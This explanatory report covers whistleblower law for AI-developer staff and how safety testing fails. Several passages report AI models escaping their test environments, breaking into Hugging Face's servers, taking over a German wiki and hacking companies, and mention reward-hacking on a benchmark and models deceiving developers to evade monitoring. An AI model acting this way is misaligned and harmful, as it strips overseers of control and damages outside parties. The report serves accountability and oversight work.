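# Whistleblower protections and safety-concern reviews at AI developers

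## What a safety-testing failure is, and why staff reports matter

Whistleblower protections are rules that forbid employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger. In the AI industry, they mainly concern staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Statutes usually define these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. Before such a company releases a model, its employees test whether the model could help someone do very serious harm, and its managers use the results to decide on the release. Outsiders see little of this process beyond what the company publishes. If a test goes wrong or a manager dismisses its result, the employees who ran the test may be the only ones who can report it.

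### From test to release decision

Developers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. To test for biological risk, staff check whether the model can give a person with only basic technical training meaningfully more help towards creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 could. To test for cyber risk, they have the model try to break into practice software. Each developer publishes a safety framework listing the dangers it tests for and what it will do when a test shows one.

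OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to show how a test result leads to a decision. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

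Every model within the framework's scope first goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. To find the most the model can do, testers use its strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses requests. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks on the model by human specialists, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

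If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. The group judges whether the protections are good enough and may recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee, and is free to reject the advice. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's.

This procedure is changing. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Everyone above the testers still works from a written summary, so a committee member who reads a score does not see the runs behind it.

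Some of these promises also have legal weight. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, as meeting its duties under California and European Union law. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless it adds protections that bring the risk down. A dispute about a release can therefore become a legal one. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the company disputed the accusation.

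### How testing goes wrong

A safety-testing failure occurs when a developer skips a safety test, runs it incorrectly, stops it early, reports it misleadingly or ignores its result. The developer need not have acted in bad faith. Many failures look like ordinary decisions about scope and deadlines to the people involved.

A developer can skip a safety test by classifying a model as a minor update. OpenAI's framework applies only if a new or changed model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not already cover, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. If someone describes a large change as a small one, the company runs no test, and no record shows that a result is missing. A company that announces an omission misleads nobody, though readers may think the decision unwise. For example, OpenAI says openly that it deals with the risk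 of models manipulating people mostly by monitoring them after release, and less by testing them beforehand.

OpenAI cited the growing frequency of its releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them. When the schedule is short, these slower studies are the easiest to cut, and the Capabilities Report will still include a full set of automated scores without them.

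A weaker setup than the one reported is harder to spot, because the score depends heavily on how the testers obtained it. A model that refuses half the questions, or gets little time to think, will look safer than it is. Differences in marking can also affect the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that the company's in-house version of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, lacked the published version's check that the model had reached the answer by the intended route, so a model could score by cheating. OpenAI volunteered this, so it is an example of a setup that differed, not evidence of misreporting.

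Other tests run under the wrong conditions. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026. Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after what the developer called a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

Improperly excluding test runs is the hardest safety-testing failure to detect. Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers repeat a test and report some combination of the results. It is good practice to drop a run because the computer crashed, but testers could also bring the reported figure below a threshold by dropping the runs in which the model showed the most dangerous capability. Only someone with access to the logs could tell which had happened, because the published figure would look the same.

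Finally, a result may never reach the people who need it, either because somebody withholds it or because nobody passes it on. The best-documented example comes from the largest incident so far.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models being tested on their ability to find and exploit security flaws escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it disclosed this at once (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The failures were in the containment and in what staff did with the warnings. Reducing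 the safeguards was not itself a failure, because testing the models' full ability required it.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the models under test, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that response did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen in May. It has not suggested that anyone hid this from them, but the effect on the decision to restart was much the same as if someone had.

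The intrusion peaked between July 11 and 13. The public first heard of it on July 16 from the victim, Hugging Face. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and said it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI investigated, found its connection to the intrusion on July 20, and publicly took responsibility the next day.

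The warnings from May and June became public on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. METR thanked the company for interviews with staff and about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity, and called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

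Others were less impressed. OpenAI limited the outside review to July 7–13, which excluded a separate compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after those dates, and gave the reviewers only a few days on site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, on the underlying problem that groups such as METR have access only at the company's discretion and so have reason to stay on good terms with it. These criticisms are compatible with the more favorable view, since the reviewers still saw far more than outsiders normally do.

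*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a September 4 Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, described a second episode, in which OpenAI models took over a German programming wiki from May onwards. Outside researchers had found traces of the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI models. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, when some investigators tried to widen their inquiry. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation and said the wiki activity did not belong in the Hugging Face report because it was unrelated. The public evidence does not settle whether the anonymous accounts or OpenAI's denial is right.

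OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after the story appeared. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised its own framework. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode, though the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki and declined to give the date.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its models during testing, but refused to give details of all of them. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public its testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while missing or ignoring signs that it wasn't. If a court agrees,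 this would be a clear example of a testing setup weaker than the one reported. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* includes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Outsiders learned of the July breach from Hugging Face, the company that suffered it, and of the wiki from researchers and from reporters' anonymous sources. OpenAI staff had seen something wrong about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. It is uncertain whether a formal report in May would have prevented the breach, because the people who saw the early signs may not have understood them. But a report might at least have brought those signs to the leaders who restarted the tests in July.

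Better outside inspection may make staff reports less necessary. In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving four evaluators, including METR, what it calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This should help, but the access depends on what OpenAI and the evaluators agree each assessment needs, and evaluators can't ask for a run unless they know, as the person who ran it does, that it exists.

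### Two questions, and the terms they need

Whether a company properly investigates a tester's report of a failure is separate from whether the tester is harmed for making it. A company might fix the test and then push out the employee who complained, or it might leave the employee alone and never read the complaint. Whistleblower laws mainly address retaliation and leave much of the investigation to the company. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets any employee report a possible breach, and promises to "track and appropriately investigate" the report and take corrective action if the investigation finds that the evidence supports it. The promise does not specify who investigates, what they must examine or how long they may take.

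A disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger, made inside the organisation or to an outside body. A tester's message to a manager and a letter to a regulator are both disclosures. A disclosure is *protected* only if its content, its recipient and the person making it all meet a statute's conditions, so a statute may well cover the letter but not the message.

Retaliation, or reprisal, is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that an employer imposes because of a protected disclosure. The employer's motive is difficult to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who argue for stronger protection,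 observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that almost nobody could prove such a case to be retaliation. OpenAI's motive for dismissing three safety researchers that autumn is also in dispute. Koch and his co-authors describe that case in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

The law usually requires a person who reports a concern to have a reasonable belief in it. They need not be right, but they must have grounds that a similar person in their position would accept. If a member of the team that saw the unauthorised internet access in May had reported it as a danger, and it had later proved harmless, the belief would still have been reasonable, because the team had seen the access and knew the test's rules forbade it. A rumour from another department would be much weaker grounds for a report.

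### How the subject arose in 2024

AI developers commonly ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid sharing the employer's information. Some have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid any criticism of the employer. The question of whistleblower protection came to public notice in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have bound him for life. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law had offered him little protection.

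In June of that year, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. Companies could not close that gap by changing their contracts. A bill now before Congress would also protect people who report dangers, but until something like it passes, a tester with an alarming result must first consider whether anyone has broken a law.

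## Which American laws protect a report today

Whether American law protects a tester who reports a danger depends on who the tester is, what the report is about, who receives it and where the tester works. An employee with an accurate and serious warning can lose protection by sending it to the wrong person. The workplace matters because each state has its own employment law and because some protections apply only at frontier developers, companies listed on a stock exchange or federal contractors.

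No federal statute specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies, so most of their protection comes from state law. California's law matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

### California's general law

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) forbids employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation. Employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach. They must have "reasonable cause to believe" that a breach occurred, which is equivalent to the reasonable-belief test.

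The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company cannot argue that a tester who flagged a bad test was only doing their work. It also covers employees whom the employer suspects of reporting, employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, and employees whose relatives have blown the whistle.

Under the statute's exception for trade secrets, an employer may still enforce its rules on them and act against employees who break those rules. A tester who attaches confidential details of how the company trains its models therefore takes a risk, which they may avoid by describing only the result.

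A bigger limitation is that section 1102.5 protects only reports of illegality. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gives an example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while California was still debating its AI law. A company's tests show that a model can, with a little manipulation, provide extremely effective help in making a biological weapon, but the company releases it anyway. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who tells the government about it.

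### What SB 53 added

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, narrowed this gap when it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their staff can now report certain dangers as well as breaches of the law, including SB 53 itself.

To report a danger, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a *catastrophic risk* makes the company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

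- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

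These conditions exclude some serious warnings. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. The definition also excludes a model that helps a human carry out a cyberattack of any size, because a human is directing the attack.

Only a "covered employee" can use this protection for reports of danger. The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the term broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only safety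 staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A tester who runs biological-risk evaluations should qualify on either reading, but an engineer who finds a discarded test run while repairing a server might not.

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, though some long-term contractors might persuade a court that they are really employees. Developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses or to run safety evaluations, so the laws leave out people who are well placed to see a testing failure. Outside evaluation companies are also unprotected, and a developer that disliked their findings could stop hiring them.

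SB 53 also protects a covered employee's warning of danger only if it goes to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Read literally, this list leaves out a company lawyer who has no authority over the employee and no responsibility for safety incidents. It also leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their own incident reports there. Even a protected warning may achieve little, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law.

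### Reporting a breach of SB 53

The protection for reporting breaches is more useful to most testers, because SB 53 turned several promises about safety testing into legal duties. A large frontier developer (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

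Many of the failures described earlier could break these rules. A large developer that skips a test its framework promises has failed to comply with the framework, and one that publishes a score without the most alarming runs may have made a misleading statement. An employee who reports either one does not have to estimate how many people might die. They also do not have to be a covered employee, because SB 53 preserves every employee's right under section 1102.5 to report legal violations to a government agency.

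Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, so staff can report a failure to do so. An incident can qualify without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, so whether a tester has an incident to report may depend on whether the behavior appeared in such a test or in ordinary use.

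The protection extends only as far as the company's duties. If a company's framework contains few commitments, staff have few breaches to report, and a company that runs a poor test but describes it accurately may break no rule. For example, an employee could reasonably oppose OpenAI's publicly stated decision to rely mainly on monitoring to address the risk of manipulation, but could not call it a breach.

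The events before the Hugging Face breach show how much legal protection depends on what a report alleges. The OpenAI team that saw models reaching the internet in May 2026 was seeing something close to a model evading its developer's control. To report it as a catastrophic risk, the team would have needed grounds to foresee mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and what they saw would hardly have supported that. A report about the company's public statements might have had a better chance of protection. If OpenAI had by May already given the public the assurances about its testing that California now disputes, an employee who knew otherwise could have reported them as misleading.

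### New York's broader standard

Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, which predates the state's AI law, protects employees in every industry who report an employer's activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or list the ways in which the harm must occur. The Institute for Law & AI interprets it as covering significant harm to even one person.

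New York's statute also covers more people than California's. Its definition of an employee includes former employees and individual contractors who have no employees, so it gives a freelance tester protection that California's does not. It also covers people who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it.

A New York employee may report a problem to a supervisor or a "public body", a term that includes courts, government agencies, law enforcement, and any member of Congress or of a state legislature. Before going to a public body, the employee must usually make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. This could be difficult for a tester who learns of a danger two days before a release. But the employee can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that telling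 the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. A tester whose manager has read the result and approved the release anyway could probably rely on the last exception.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not add to this protection because it has no whistleblower section. Earlier drafts had whistleblower protections that the final version lacks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

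New York testers still have some protection under Section 740, which already covers warnings of danger. From January, employees will also be able to report breaches of the RAISE Act. Like California's SB 53, the Act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibits all frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. New York still lacks SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent such reports and its requirement for an anonymous reporting channel inside the company.

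### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects whistleblowers and copies most of California's wording, including the definition of a covered employee and the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients, which avoids California's odd separation between company reports and staff reports.

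These protections start on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a framework starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So an employee in Illinois will not be able to report a breach of that duty under SB 315 during 2027. Employees will be able to report misleading statements about catastrophic risk that year, because the Act's ban on them has no such delay.

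SB 315 also provides that it creates no private right of action, meaning a right for individuals to sue over violations. An employee who faces retaliation would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place. The older law may well be better. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it applies to all employees in Illinois and protects those who believe in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety.

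Connecticut passed a similar provision in May 2026 as part of a broader law that takes effect in stages from October. The provision bars frontier developers from having rules or contracts that let them punish staff who handle catastrophic risks and reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It also protects anyone who already counts as a whistleblower under Connecticut law.

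### Why there is no general federal law

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Congress has made exceptions for whistleblowers through separate statutes for particular industries and subjects, including railways, aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining, but it has not passed one for AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to most private employers, but it concerns hazards to workers, and a dangerous model mainly threatens people outside the company.

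Court decisions fill some of the gap. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges in 44 states recognise an exception that stops employers from dismissing people for reasons contrary to public policy. But courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific breach of a statute, and a tester whose model is dangerous but lawful cannot do that.

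Two federal laws on financial misconduct can sometimes protect a report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, breaches of securities rules, or bank, mail or wire fraud to a supervisor or to the federal government. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers unlisted companies too, and protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee who has reported only inside the company.

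To use either law, a tester has to present a safety problem as a financial one. OpenAI employees tried this in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, they argued that failing to keep public safety commitments amounted to misleading investors. They also objected to agreements that they believed obstructed reports to the SEC, which an SEC rule forbids. A company could avoid the argument about safety commitments by making none, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act make that harder by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

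### Listed companies and federal contractors

When a developer becomes a listed company, its employees gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection. Google DeepMind's American staff already have it because its parent, Alphabet, is listed. A listed company also makes many more statements to investors. Suppose its annual report describes biological-risk tests on every new model, and a tester knows that the company skipped one. An internal message about this could be a protected report of shareholder fraud if the omission would matter to investors. If the company ran the test and described the result honestly, Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect a tester for reporting that the model was dangerous.

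41 U.S.C. 4712 protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. They may report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal officials who oversee the contract, a law enforcement agency, a court, or a manager or colleague at the company who is responsible for investigating or dealing with misconduct. A parallel statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers defence contractors. Both statutes make an exception for work done for the intelligence agencies.

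These statutes come closest to protecting AI testers under federal law, but their reach is uncertain. Their wording does not require the danger to arise from the government work, but an employer would probably argue that it must, especially if the government had bought only a few subscriptions and the dispute concerned an unrelated model.

A federal contract can also remove protection, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade staff to share certain test results with state officials, a tester who sent them to the California attorney general might have no protection under SB 53. The exclusion for lawful federal activity may likewise leave employees unprotected when they report concerns about how the military will use a model.

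A federal law could also override SB 53, which testers in California depend on. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to block states from regulating AI, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) notes.

### One warning, four recipients

Suppose an employee who tests models for biological risks finds that a new model gives novices substantial help in producing a dangerous virus. The company considers the result, follows its framework, publishes an accurate summary and decides to release the model with safeguards. The tester reasonably believes the safeguards are too weak, but nobody has broken a law. Assuming each statute applies to the workplace, the table shows whether it would protect the tester for reporting this concern to a manager, a state attorney general, a member of Congress or a journalist.

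| Statute | (a) Manager | (b) State attorney general | (c) Member of Congress | (d) Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No, because there is no breach of law | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk threshold | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after notifying a supervisor | Yes, usually after notifying a supervisor | No |
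| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No whistleblower section | No whistleblower section | No whistleblower section | No whistleblower section |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk threshold | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, because there is no fraud or securities violation | No | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No, because there is no securities violation | No | No | No |
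| 41 U.S.C. 4712 (federal contractors) | Yes, if the manager is responsible for dealing with misconduct | Arguably, as a law enforcement agency | Yes | No |

SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the phrase may not include members of Congress. A cautious tester in California would report to the attorney general instead. A colleague in the New York office could write to a senator after giving their supervisor a chance to respond.

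None of these statutes protects a disclosure to the press. SB 53 bans only agreements that block reports to the recipients listed in the law, and journalists are not among them. Some commentary on SB 53 could mislead employees about this. Bloomberg Government describes it as banning agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* refers to employees who "warn the public".

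If the company publishes a misleading summary, California's section 1102.5 would then protect the tester for telling the manager or the attorney general. It would also protect colleagues outside the safety team. If the company is listed and the summary misled investors, Sarbanes-Oxley might apply as well. A report to the journalist would still be unprotected.

### How high the threshold should be

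California's legislators deliberately set a high threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". One argument for a high threshold is that claims about AI risk are often speculative. If any employee could gain legal protection by predicting a disaster, a company might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had objected to a release. Limiting protection to extreme risks, and to the staff who work on them, should produce fewer and better-informed reports.

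The Institute for Law & AI, which favors stronger protection, accepts that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

A threshold of 50 casualties is a poor answer to the reasonable concern about speculation. A tester can measure whether a model helps a novice complete a laboratory procedure, but nobody can measure how many people that help will eventually harm. The threshold therefore encourages the tester to speculate beyond the evidence, because a more modest warning is unprotected. The requirement of reasonable belief already excludes rumours and guesses, and New York and the federal government both use the lower standard of a substantial and specific danger.

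Whether a report keeps secrets safe depends mainly on who receives it, and much less on how many people the danger threatens. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of substantial risk need not reveal a trade secret, and that staff who need to share one can give it to the authorities in confidence. They add that there are few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. This is weak evidence about the AI industry, where few people have reported anything under such laws. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and requires state officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

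New York's law is harder to defend on this point. Its definition of a public body includes any member or employee of an elected local government, so a tester could in principle send details of a biological capability to a city councillor's assistant. A better law would combine New York's standard of danger with a short list of recipients like California's. The list would name officials who can handle sensitive information and state clearly whether Congress is included.

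There is little evidence yet on whether protected reports from AI staff are mostly serious or mostly speculative. Starting January 1, 2027, the California attorney general must publish an annual summary, with names removed, of the reports covered employees make under SB 53.

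## Which European and British laws protect a report

An employee in Dublin or Paris can report a testing failure to more recipients than a colleague in San Francisco can, including a journalist in some circumstances, and still be legally protected. The protection comes from the European Union's AI Act and an older whistleblower law that the Act refers to. Neither is part of the law in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, or in Switzerland, where several American developers have research offices.

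### Article 87 and its starting date

The AI Act deals with whistleblowers in one sentence, Article 87 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). It applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law. The Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2019), already protected people who reported breaches of EU rules in listed fields such as product safety, nuclear safety and data protection.

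Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission had warned that protection would not automatically extend to reports about the AI Act before then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports staff at AI companies, disagreed. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Act is a product-safety law, so the Directive already covered it. That argument still matters to anyone who reported before August 2026. A European employee who reported OpenAI's escaping models in May 2026, for example, would have had to rely on it or on the Directive's separate coverage of network security.

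The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 87 or its date. It did postpone the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so employees cannot yet report breaches of those rules. The rules for the most capable models already apply, and have since August 2025.

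### Which testing failures break the AI Act

Those rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer that skips a dangerous-capability test may well be in breach of Article 55.

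The biological-risk tester who thinks a released model's safeguards are too weak also has a better case than in California. The tester can argue that weak safeguards breach the duty to reduce systemic risk, without having to predict 50 casualties. The tester needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope. The Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. But the tester must still connect the danger to a rule of EU law, because the Directive does not protect a report merely because it describes a danger.

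The main uncertainty is whether the law protects reports about unreleased models. Article 2(8) of the Act, in the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory hosts, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive, consider it unclear whether the law protects reports of risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. A developer whose model escaped during a test could argue that the Act did not yet apply. But the Act requires developers to evaluate their models, so it would be odd if the exclusion covered every evaluation done before release. An employee has a stronger claim to protection once the company has released the model without the required test.

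### Internal, external and public reports

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and assign an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must tell the person who made the report what action they have taken or plan to take, and why. They don't have to finish investigating by then. A frontier developer could release the model in question well before the three months are up.

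An employee may instead report to their country's designated authority without first telling the employer. The authority must also acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. It must later tell the employee how any investigation ended.

The Directive protects a person who goes public in three situations:

- They reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
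- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy evidence.

Under the Directive's text, someone whose internal report goes unanswered must also report to an authority to meet the first condition. Koivula and Koch describe this condition more loosely, as if the internal report were enough. The second condition could matter when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

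If the employer then dismisses or demotes the reporter, the Directive reverses the usual burden of proof. The employee must show that they made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". If the Directive had covered the senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, the company would have had to prove its allegation of sex discrimination.

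The Directive also covers contractors, including the freelance testers whom California's law leaves out, as well as suppliers' staff, job applicants and former employees. However, employees sue under national law, which varies by country. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had passed its own version by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission review found faults in several, including in their protection against retaliation. Some countries may also be slow to add the AI Act to their lists of covered laws, and an employer could use that delay as an argument in court.

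### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a model's developer, or to a provider of the AI systems that the Office supervises, can use it to report harmful practices or other breaches of the Act. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents.

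Reporters can remain anonymous while they follow the case and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, says that three staff members receive the reports and need the reporter's consent to pass identifying information to anyone else, but that it cannot verify these protections in practice. A secure inbox also cannot prevent an employer from working out who made a report, since only two or three people may know about an event such as a discarded test run. The Directive still protects a reporter identified this way, on the usual conditions.

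According to eucrim, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether the case is within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies and national authorities equally. However, Koivula and Koch, writing before Article 87 took effect, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection.

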